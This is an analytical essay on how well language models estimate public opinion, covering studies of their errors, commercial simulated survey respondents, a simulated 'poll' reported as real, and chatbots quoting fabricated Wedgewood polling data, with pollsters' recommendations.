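The two errors can occur together. Suppose the 69% who would give money guess that 50% of others would, and the remaining 31% guess that 27% would. The willing group gives the higher figure, as the false-consensus effect predicts. But both groups guess too low, and the average guess is 43%.

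People also overestimate how extreme their political opponents are. Levendusky and Malhotra (2015) found that Americans overestimated how divided the public was along party lines, and misjudged the other party more than their own. Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) studied the same error in *The Perception Gap*, written for the organisation More in Common. Yudkin told the broadcaster VOA that Democrats and Republicans think about twice as many of their opponents hold extreme views as actually do. Democrats guessed that about half of Republicans would agree that properly controlled immigration can be good for America, but 85% did. Republicans guessed that almost half of Democrats think most police are bad people, when the real figure was 15%.

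More in Common works to reduce political division, so it has an interest in showing that Americans disagree less than they think. The largest gaps it reports between guessed and actual opinion also depend on the choice of statement. In its report *What We Get Wrong About Each Other*, 93% of Republicans agree that Americans have a responsibility to learn from their past, while Democrats guess that 35% do. Few people would reject such a mild statement, and some Democrats may have read it as a reference to current disputes about teaching history.

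### People and models answering the same questions

Meister and colleagues also gave their test of language models to crowd workers. For each question, four workers estimated what percentage of a group, such as Republicans or women, would choose each answer. The questions came from Pew's surveys and the book ratings. The researchers left out the international questions because workers would have needed detailed knowledge of each country.

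| Who estimated, and how | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stating percentages | 0.204 |
| Claude Opus, stating percentages | 0.219 |
| GPT-4, writing thirty sample answers | 0.237 |
| People, stating percentages | 0.250 |
| GPT-3.5, stating percentages | 0.259 |

GPT-4's error was 18% smaller than people's when it stated percentages, but only 5% smaller when it produced sample answers. Meister and colleagues warn that doing better than people is a low bar, since people are known to predict their opponents' opinions poorly. Few would trust a survey that asked participants to guess what others think, and the models were only slightly more accurate than such guesses. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. An overall average can't show whether a model does better than people on the questions where people's guesses are most biased.

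Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, looked at one such bias, the exaggeration of party differences. The American National Election Studies ask people for their own position on an issue, usually on a seven-point scale, and also where they would place each party. Jeoung's team put the second question to six models for ten issues. They measured exaggeration with a number γ:

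Estimated Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

The estimate is exact if γ is 0. A positive γ shifts the party's estimated position away from its opponent. The average γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. The table applies some of these values to a hypothetical issue on which the parties' supporters are one point apart, assuming the same γ for both parties.

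| | γ | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real averages | – | 3.50 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| People's guesses | 0.44 | 3.06 | 4.94 | 1.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 2.61 | 5.39 | 2.78 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.84 | 6.16 | 4.32 |

On these figures, people estimate the gap at nearly twice its real size, and GPT-4 at nearly three times. But γ varied widely between questions, and there were only ten. The survey also asks about "the Democratic Party" rather than typical Democrats. A party's politicians may hold more extreme positions than its voters, so some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate about the party. The comparison between people and models is sounder than the comparison of either with voters, because people and models answered the same question.

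Jeoung and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the representativeness heuristic, a shortcut in which people treat a trait as typical of a group because it is more common there than elsewhere. Red hair seems typically Irish, for example, even though only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, because the share worldwide is under 2%. Explaining the shortcut in the prompt lowered five of the six models' scores on the study's index of stereotyping for these questions, but a lower score doesn't guarantee that the estimated averages were right.

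### Predicting what people find appropriate

Models from 2025 did far better against people in a test of everyday norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. A sample of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate each behaviour was from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings with a mean error of 0.68 points, and every participant's own ratings were further from the averages than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.76), GPT-5 (0.81) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.87) were each closer than at least 98% of participants.

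The comparison was uneven, however, because the models had to predict the average rating, while the participants said what they themselves found appropriate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who give such ratings are largely reporting a shared norm, but they also recommend a test in which both models and people predict the average.

In their published figures, the typical standard error of a scenario's average was 0.32. With 40 ratings per scenario, that implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average. Even people who knew every average perfectly would therefore have more than twice GPT-4.5's error if they gave their own ratings instead of predicting the average.

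Predicting an average is also easier than predicting a distribution, since very different distributions can share an average. On a ten-point scale from 0 to 9, an average of 4.5 could mean that everyone chose 4 or 5, or that half the public chose 0 and half chose 9. Predicting the distribution requires nine separate shares (the tenth follows from the rest) instead of a single number.

The choice of scenarios also improved GPT-5's results. Its predictions explained 91% of the variation in the average ratings, but much of that variation is between obvious cases, such as fighting in church and drinking water in the park. A similar effect inflated Wang's correlation across European survey questions.

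The models' remaining errors tended to be similar. Participants rated reading in church about 6.5 on average, perhaps because they pictured hymn books and scripture, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Claude's and Gemini's predictions were also too low. Across all scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging several models' predictions would remove only part of the error.

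Predicting differences between countries is a harder test because obvious cases no longer give models an advantage. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 scenarios by 25,422 people in 90 societies. For each scenario, the study tested whether a model could tell which societies found the behaviour more acceptable.

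| Model | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Average correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. Prompting in local languages helped only modestly. The human samples were not representative, with students making up 70% of respondents on average. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its correlation with their ratings.

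Newer models still misjudge how much people vary. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash simulate participants in social science experiments. In one experiment, each model had two conditions within which every simulated participant gave the same answer. Too little variety inflates the results of an experiment, because researchers often express an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation doubles the effect even if both averages are right. The paper promotes Chiron, a rival model that its authors adapted to reproduce human behaviour, so they have an interest in showing the other models' weaknesses.

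Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, what an onlooker would do and should do when someone breaks a norm. The models predicted gossip and confrontation more often than people did, and their answers about the strength of people's emotions varied less. People expected more restraint, especially from strangers, who they thought would do nothing in about 60% of cases. The researchers did not observe actual reactions, so if people misjudge how others react, a model that disagrees with them could be closer to the truth.

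### Whether models repeat people's misperceptions

A model's training text includes polls, which could correct a misperception, and what people write about their opponents, which could reinforce it. A direct test would ask people and current models to estimate the same percentages, on questions where people are known to err in one direction, and compare both sets of estimates with a good poll. For example, if asked what share of people are willing to give money for the climate, a model might answer close to the true 69% or close to the 43% that people guess. No such test of 2025 or 2026 models seems to exist.

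Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to predict people's guesses about how many of their compatriots would give money. When the prompt gave only a country's name, Claude's predictions were off by 7.6 points on average. Adding the share who were really willing reduced Claude's error to about 5 points but raised GPT-4o mini's from 9.0 to 13.8. GPT-4o mini put too much weight on the true figure, so it underestimated the gap between people's guesses and the true share.

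The survey results were public before three of the four models finished training. But swapping the country names while keeping the other data hardly changed the errors, which suggests that the models relied more on the figures in the prompt than on memory. The study shows that a model can predict a public misperception when asked about it, but not which figure the same model would give someone who simply asked how many people are willing.

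*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) builds simulated partisans meant to approximate the mistaken beliefs that Democrats and Republicans hold about each other. A model given a persona may therefore reproduce that kind of person's beliefs about the public, including the mistaken ones.

The closest thing to a direct test used an older model, GPT-4o. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American partisans for their own views on environmentally friendly consumption and their guesses about the other party's views. They also had GPT-4o answer the same six questions as a typical member of each party. The table shows how far the average estimates were from the real averages.

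| Error, in standard deviations | About Republicans | About Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the other party | 1.49 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o in the role of a party member | 0.61 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o portrayed Republicans as more hostile to green products than they were and Democrats as keener on them, making the gap between the parties about three and a half times its real size. Its portrayal of Republicans was still much more accurate than Democrats' guesses, but its portrayal of Democrats was less accurate than Republicans' average guess. The model could therefore correct Democrats' misperceptions of Republicans but add to Republicans' misperceptions of Democrats.

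The participants then talked for ten minutes to GPT-4o, which played an opponent, and guessed again. Democrats' guesses became much more accurate, and Republicans' improved slightly. The Republicans' improvement is less surprising than it looks from the table, because many individuals' guesses were further off than the average guess, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. GPT-4o's figures also come from token probabilities, which may differ from what it wrote in conversation. This part of the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions a second time.

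## Use in polling, campaigns and chatbots, and its risks

Pollsters, companies and political campaigns already use language models to simulate survey respondents. About half of American adults use chatbots, which also answer questions about public opinion. The harm from a wrong estimate depends on who relies on it and for what decision. Much of the evidence on how these estimates are used comes from vendors and press reports, so it is weaker than the evidence on their accuracy.

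### Who uses simulated respondents

Gallup is testing simulated respondents with Simile, a company founded by some of the Stanford researchers behind Park's interview-based twins. Marlar and Ritter describe the project in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's probability panel gave in-depth interviews. An AI agent uses each person's interview and survey answers to predict their response to a new question, and Gallup compares the predictions with answers from its panel. For the whole population, the simulated distributions were close enough for Gallup to continue, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. The announcement gives no error figures. Gallup plans to measure how accuracy changes on other topics, in subgroups and as the agents' information gets older.

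Gallup promises not to use simulated responses in its published population estimates or in place of people in its tracking surveys. It sees more potential in using them to test questions before a survey, explore new ideas and model hard-to-reach populations. However, simulated samples did worst in the tests on uncommon groups, which casts doubt on using them for hard-to-reach populations.

Simile's website advertises a platform built on Gallup's panel as "empirically validated", while Gallup describes the validation as still in progress. *Necessary for What?* (2026), a study of the personal details given to simulated respondents, cites a report that Simile raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, five months after raising $100 million. One customer is the pharmacy chain CVS. According to Gizmodo, a CVS executive has asked Simile's simulated people about pet medicine and values that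 they never tire of questions. CVS plans to expand to 100,000 of them and ask about store layouts and new products. Verasight's tests suggest that the larger number will add almost no accuracy.

Aaru, another vendor, asks to be judged on what people do rather than what they say. It cites a survey by its partner Ernst & Young in which 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died, and contrasts this with how many clients actually stay. This is a fair argument for predicting behavior, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what people think. According to Fortune, Aaru pitches prospective clients by rerunning one of their old surveys without seeing the results. This is a good test only if the results were never published, since otherwise the model may have been trained on them.

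The Express Tribune reported that a California campaign relied mainly on Aaru for its polling, and that a poll of 5,000 simulated respondents took no more than a minute. Aaru's forecast for the 2024 presidential election narrowly favored Harris, who lost. Its co-founder Cameron Fink told Semafor afterwards that the forecast was within the margin of error. A margin of error doesn't measure how closely a simulated sample matches real opinion, though. Semafor's reporter noted that surveys of real people also got most of their predictions wrong.

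The polling company Ipsos used AI personas during the 2024 British general election to explore how voters might react to the campaign. Its report *Marginal Moments* says that reading statements from local candidates led four in five personas to prefer a candidate from a party they had not previously preferred. A shift that large would be extraordinary among real voters. The personas may have overreacted to the statements, as Verasight's personas did to news summaries in their prompts. Ipsos warned that its personas could not fully replicate human decisions and were most useful in early creative work.

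### The case for simulated respondents

Polling real people has become hard. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000 and suggests testing questions on simulated respondents before asking people. Schneier on Security's early piece *Using AI for Political Polling* argues that a model can also answer questions nobody has asked before, produce more data on populations too small to poll, and respond to follow-up questions at once.

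In CMOtech UK, the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, a supporter of simulated respondents, says that those from the vendor Electric Twin fell within the same range as real people on most of the questions in a large study. This doesn't show how large the errors were on the other questions, and a customer can't identify those questions in advance.

The savings are also smaller than they appear when simulation is compared with a $20,000 survey. Morris and colleagues estimate that 15,000 interviews on Verasight's online panel would cost $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each. Simulation saves the most money on people who are expensive to reach, but Rothschild and colleagues expect it to be least accurate for them.

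The strongest case for using simulated respondents is in testing questionnaires. For example, a programming mistake might send people who don't drive to questions about driving. A few hundred simulated runs can expose the mistake before real respondents encounter it. This works even if the simulated answers don't match public opinion, because the researcher is checking the questionnaire and can confirm every problem by looking at it.

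### Should a poll require people?

Kennedy explained that Pew objects to the simulations regardless of how accurate they are. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys" and that Pew does not create or model synthetic public opinion. This rule concerns whose views the results represent, and Pew does use AI for other tasks, such as writing code and sorting open-ended answers into categories.

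FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, takes a similar position in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). It argues that polls give people an equal chance to be heard, while a simulation only infers what they would probably say. NORC, the research organization behind the General Social Survey, also defends human data in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. All three organizations work with human polls, so they have an interest in distinguishing them from simulations.

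Gallup replies that researchers have long used statistical models to predict attitudes, and that simulated responses continue this tradition. Both sides can accept simulations labeled as predictions. They disagree mainly about whether simulations can do the job of a poll, which includes discovering that opinion has changed for reasons nobody predicted. A model can reflect such a change only if it receives some information about it, whereas a respondent can report a new opinion without explaining where it came from. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), published in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, similarly concludes that simulated respondents may make useful predictions but differ fundamentally from human beings.

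FiftyPlusOne also has a statistical reason for leaving simulated polls out of its averages. Averaging polls reduces error when their errors differ. If ten polls have independent errors of about 3 points each, their average has an error of only about 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has an error of about 2.7 points. Simulated polls probably have strongly correlated errors because they draw on similar models, news and earlier polls. Real polls also share some errors, as they did in the 2026 midterms, but each one adds new answers.

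### A simulation reported as a poll

In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem and that 43.6% understood that the US rate was higher than in comparable countries. FiftyPlusOne pointed out that Aaru had produced both figures by simulation for the organization Heartland Forward. The release disclosed this at the bottom. According to Tangermann, in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, Axios later added a note identifying Aaru as an AI simulation firm. FiftyPlusOne found another simulated "poll", from the Public Sentiment Institute, in the same week.

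The figure on what Americans understood was especially doubtful because digital twins in earlier tests tended to answer factual questions far too well. A health campaign that relied on such a figure could misjudge how much the public still needed to learn.

The reporting on Aaru's maternal health numbers was misleading because readers had no way to tell that the "Americans" in the story were simulated. Nobody has shown that the numbers were wrong, but the reporting was misleading even if they were accurate.

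### Fabricated polls in chatbot answers

On October 20, 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up survey data. It had published polls since June, and the New York Times and other organizations had included them in their collections. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, write that they had asked who ran the firm, confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling, and reviewed its statement of methods. The firm also took donations for polls and sent FiftyPlusOne raw data, which turned out to be fraudulent. Wedgewood confessed after FiftyPlusOne asked it to comment on an investigation of those data.

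By then chatbots were quoting the Wedgewood polls. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports on a project that asked seven AI platforms common voter questions about 63 competitive races. It collected 151,872 answers between July 24 and October 20. Of these, 869 answers about 15 of the races quoted a Wedgewood poll. Copilot gave 298 of them, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147, Perplexity 79, ordinary Google results 41, Google's AI Mode 33 and Gemini 13.

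The 869 answers are only 0.6% of the total, which includes answers about the 48 races in which no Wedgewood figure appeared. If the project collected the same number of answers for each race, about 2.4% of the answers about the 15 affected races contained a fabricated figure. Many questions were also unrelated to polls, so the share was probably higher among answers about who was ahead.

The platforms cited websites that collect polls, such as 270toWin (in 481 answers) and RealClearPolling (in 261), but never Wedgewood's own website. They cited FiftyPlusOne, which later exposed the fraud, in 97 answers. Of 122 answers about races in Georgia, 34 presented the Wedgewood poll as the latest one and 23 gave its sample size. None of the answers the project reviewed included any doubt about the pollster.

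In the Wedgewood case, the chatbots repeated a number that somebody else had invented, and a voter who checked the same websites would have found the same figure. Most of the errors in earlier sections arose because the model estimated opinion wrongly, as when Pew's twins gave near-universal answers. Better simulation or calibration would not have helped in the Wedgewood case. The remedy is to check who conducted a poll and to remove retracted polls quickly. The count doesn't show how far the answers misled anyone, because a fabricated figure can be close to the real one.

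Another fake pollster had less success. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reported in August that Median Strategies had admitted to faking results in two races. According to PBS, the campaign of Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass had promoted one of Median's polls and a newspaper had covered it, but the main poll aggregators had left it out. Wedgewood's polls had reached chatbots through poll aggregators.

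### How many people ask

A Pew survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026 found that 8% were using chatbots for information related to the midterms. Most of them wanted information about candidates or issues (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The 8% figure doesn't measure how many people ask chatbots what the public thinks, and some people see AI-written answers in search results without opening a chatbot.

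*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarizes an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler, who found that 5% to 18% of queries in collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations were political. Users asked for facts much more often than for judgments such as whom to vote for. Users who ask what most people believe are also asking for a fact, so they may treat the answer as one even when it is the model's estimate.

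### From a wrong estimate to harm

A wrong estimate causes a bad decision only if someone trusts it and chooses differently because of it. There is strong evidence that estimates can be wrong, with errors of 10 points or more on unfamiliar questions, and customers do rely on them. Whether an error changes a decision depends on how close the choice is. If a campaign backs any policy with majority support, an estimate 10 points too low makes no difference when true support is 70%, but it reverses the decision when true support is 55%. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company or campaign making a serious mistake because of a simulated sample, though neither would have much reason to publicize one.

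Simulated surveys could harm minorities by misrepresenting their views. When a model has little information about a small group, it fills the gaps with what is typical of the larger categories the group belongs to. An organization may then mistake the result for the group's own view and design services or messages around a stereotype. If it skipped interviews to save money, it may never hear from the people who could correct it. Larger errors for uncommon groups are well established, and *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that simulated distributions can look plausible while differing greatly from a group's real opinions. Bang and colleagues advise against replacing surveys with simulations, particularly for groups that are scarce in the training data. Organizations could plausibly be misled in this way, but evidence of actual harm to a group is missing.

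A false impression of consensus could silence people who disagree. In the 1970s the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in a minority speak up less, which makes their view seem even rarer. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 oppose a policy, but 20 of them keep quiet because a chatbot told them nearly everyone supports it. If all 60 supporters speak, opposition seems to be 25% (20 of 80) instead of 40%.

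A report that presents a simulated sample as a poll is more likely than a chatbot to give a false impression of consensus. Simulated respondents often agree too much, but when Gong's team asked a model directly for percentages, the spread of answers was about right on average. Someone who asks a chatbot what the public thinks is likely to get a direct estimate or the result of a web search.

No published experiment seems to test directly whether people change their views or fall silent after a chatbot tells them what the majority thinks. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who had a bot among their peers were less likely than a control group to say they had kept their opinion, and more likely to credit their peers' ratings and reasons for the change. But the bot gave arguments as one of the peers and didn't report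 what the public believed. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people revised their opinions after discussions, with no meaningful difference by type of partner, but it too concerns persuasion in general. A direct test would randomly give people an accurate estimate of majority opinion, an exaggerated one or none, and then measure both their private views and their willingness to voice them.

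Language models that exaggerate political divides could make opponents more hostile to each other. Even the direction of this effect is uncertain, because some systems widen the gap between parties and others narrow it. The effect also depends on what users believed beforehand, since an exaggerated estimate does harm only if it replaces a better one. The study by Lira Luttges and colleagues suggests this dependence, because its results differed for Democrats and Republicans.

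Language models can also take in simulated numbers as polling data if a company publishes a simulation, a journalist or website reports it as a poll, and a later model learns from the report or finds it by searching. Separate cases document most of these steps, but nobody has yet traced one simulated figure through all of them. In the maternal-health story, a simulation entered the news as a poll. In the Wedgewood case, false figures passed from poll collections into chatbot answers.

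FiftyPlusOne fears that actual public opinion could get lost in such a loop. To see when this would happen, suppose support for a policy rises from 50% to 60%, real polls measure the rise correctly, and every simulated poll repeats the previous published average. The table shows the published average after each of three rounds of polling.

| Simulated share of polls | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
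|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 55% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Nine in ten | 51% | 51.9% | 52.7% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average still moves towards the truth as long as some real polls remain, but it moves more slowly as their share falls, and not at all if they disappear.

AI-generated responses may also contaminate real polls. Digital Watch's *Poll manipulation by AI threatens democratic accuracy, according to a new study* describes research at Dartmouth in which an AI respondent passed nearly all the checks that online surveys use to detect careless or fake participants. A few dozen such responses would have reversed the predicted winner in several 2024 polls. This is plausible when a race is close. If a candidate leads by 735 to 705 in a poll of 1,500 people, 31 extra responses for the opponent change who is ahead. The study shows that the attack is possible,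 but not that anyone carried it out in those polls.

In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, says that political leaders who learn about the public from AI may present the public with an artificial picture of itself. There is no documented case of this yet.

### What the pollsters' association recommends

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, commissioned the 2026 report by Rothschild and colleagues. The task force included researchers from Gallup and Pew, and its co-chair, Jenny Marlar, also co-wrote Gallup's announcement. The report ranks uses of AI by how easily a person can check the result. It rates drafting a questionnaire as a manageable risk, because a researcher can read the draft, and simulating answers as a high risk, because a researcher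 can't tell from reading them whether they match the public's.

The task force distinguishes three uses of simulated answers. Testing a survey before it begins is the safest. Filling in missing answers is riskier, especially for groups with few or no real respondents. Replacing respondents altogether is the riskiest, because no human data remain to constrain the result.

Every survey that uses AI should disclose which tasks the AI performed, how many humans answered, and how people validated and supervised the work. Disclosing the number of human respondents would have revealed that the maternal-health "poll" had none. Researchers should also check that a system does the task they intend, does it well, and gives similar results when they repeat a request or change the prompt or model. Success on a different task or in the past doesn't count as evidence that a system will succeed on the current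 one. Researchers also shouldn't rely only on language models to judge the output of language models.

These rules are sensible, but the report is written for survey designers, and expressly not for vendors or the general public, so the rules can't prevent a journalist from overlooking a disclosure.

### Two cheap checks

Validating a simulation usually requires the human survey it was meant to replace. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose two checks that need little or no human data. They tried the checks on nine models. Answering as men, as women or as an average person, the models rated on a six-point scale how harmful various claims were to particular groups.

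The first check is whether the simulated opinions are logically consistent. If men give a claim an average harm rating of 2 and women give it 4, the average for the whole population must be between 2 and 4. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average on every claim. If men average 2 and women average 4 on two claims, but the overall average is 3 on one and 3.8 on the other, the results are inconsistent because the first implies a population that is 50% women and the second implies 90%.

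Neumann and colleagues applied this check to 96 combinations of model, prompt and divisive topic. Only 12 were consistent with the average falling between the two groups on at least 80% of claims, and only 19 passed the stricter version. Some failures may matter little in practice. If a model gives men 4.0 and women 4.1, an average of 4.2 is illogical, but the error is small. A model asked to answer as an "average person" may also treat that as something other than a mix of men and women.

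The second check compares the gap between groups with the gap that experts expect or a small survey finds. For example, men and women should agree that a circle is round but differ on some claims about abortion. The table shows how much higher women's harm ratings were than men's. The human figures were calculated from the published differences between people and models.

| | Claims about abortion | Obviously true or false claims |
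|---|---|---|
| People | About 1.8 | About 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 3.42 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.10 | 0.11 |

The oldest model estimated the gap on abortion at nearly twice its real size, while the newer ones estimated almost no gap. A company that had learned to shrink the old model's estimates to correct for exaggeration would have made the new models' estimates worse by doing the same. The human benchmark is small, with about 1,600 ratings across 160 claims, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

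After training on 40 human-rated claims, GPT-3.5 passed the second check on every topic but still failed the stricter version of the first on most topics. No model or method passed every check. Passing would not prove that a model is accurate. Estimates of 70% support among men, 80% among women and 75% overall are consistent with each other, even if the true figures are 40%, 50% and 45%. The checks are therefore useful for rejecting a bad simulation early, before anyone pays for a full comparison with human answers.

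### Ranking uses by the cost of an error

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers campaigns a similar guide for simulated focus groups, based on the purpose of the exercise, the risk of acting on it, and how much the simulation relies on real data. In the interview with Karpas, Novelli rules out simulation for learning how voters make sense of politics, because it misses the silences and embarrassment of a real discussion. Simulation may be useful for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding whether to ally with another party. Novelli considers digital twins the most realistic option, but also the most legally difficult. The tests of twins give less reason for confidence, since in some of them a long profile added very little accuracy.

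Surveying real people is worthwhile when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose a $20,000 survey would reduce the chance of a wrong choice by 10 percentage points compared with a simulation. The survey pays for itself if the wrong choice would cost more than $200,000. The table applies the same reasoning to common uses, ordered from the least expensive errors to the most expensive.

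| Use | What an error would cost | What to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a questionnaire | A few minutes of a researcher's time | Human review |
| Suggesting hypotheses or slogans | A bad idea that later tests can reject | A human test of the ideas that survive |
| Deciding which groups to interview more | Some wasted interviews | A comparison with past surveys |
| Choosing a product or campaign message | A failed launch or lost votes | Human answers to the same question |
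| Deciding what a minority group needs | Poor treatment of people with little chance to object | Interviews with members of the group |
| Making a political decision that is hard to reverse | Lasting harm to a party or the public | A good survey |
| Publishing a figure as public opinion | Misled readers and contaminated data | A poll of real people |

A person who asks a chatbot about public opinion out of curiosity risks little. But a model may give millions of people the same wrong answer, whereas the errors in their own guesses would partly cancel out. Users can at least find out whether the model has a source or is estimating by asking for the poll's name and date and then looking it up. With a Wedgewood poll, they would also have had to check who was behind it.
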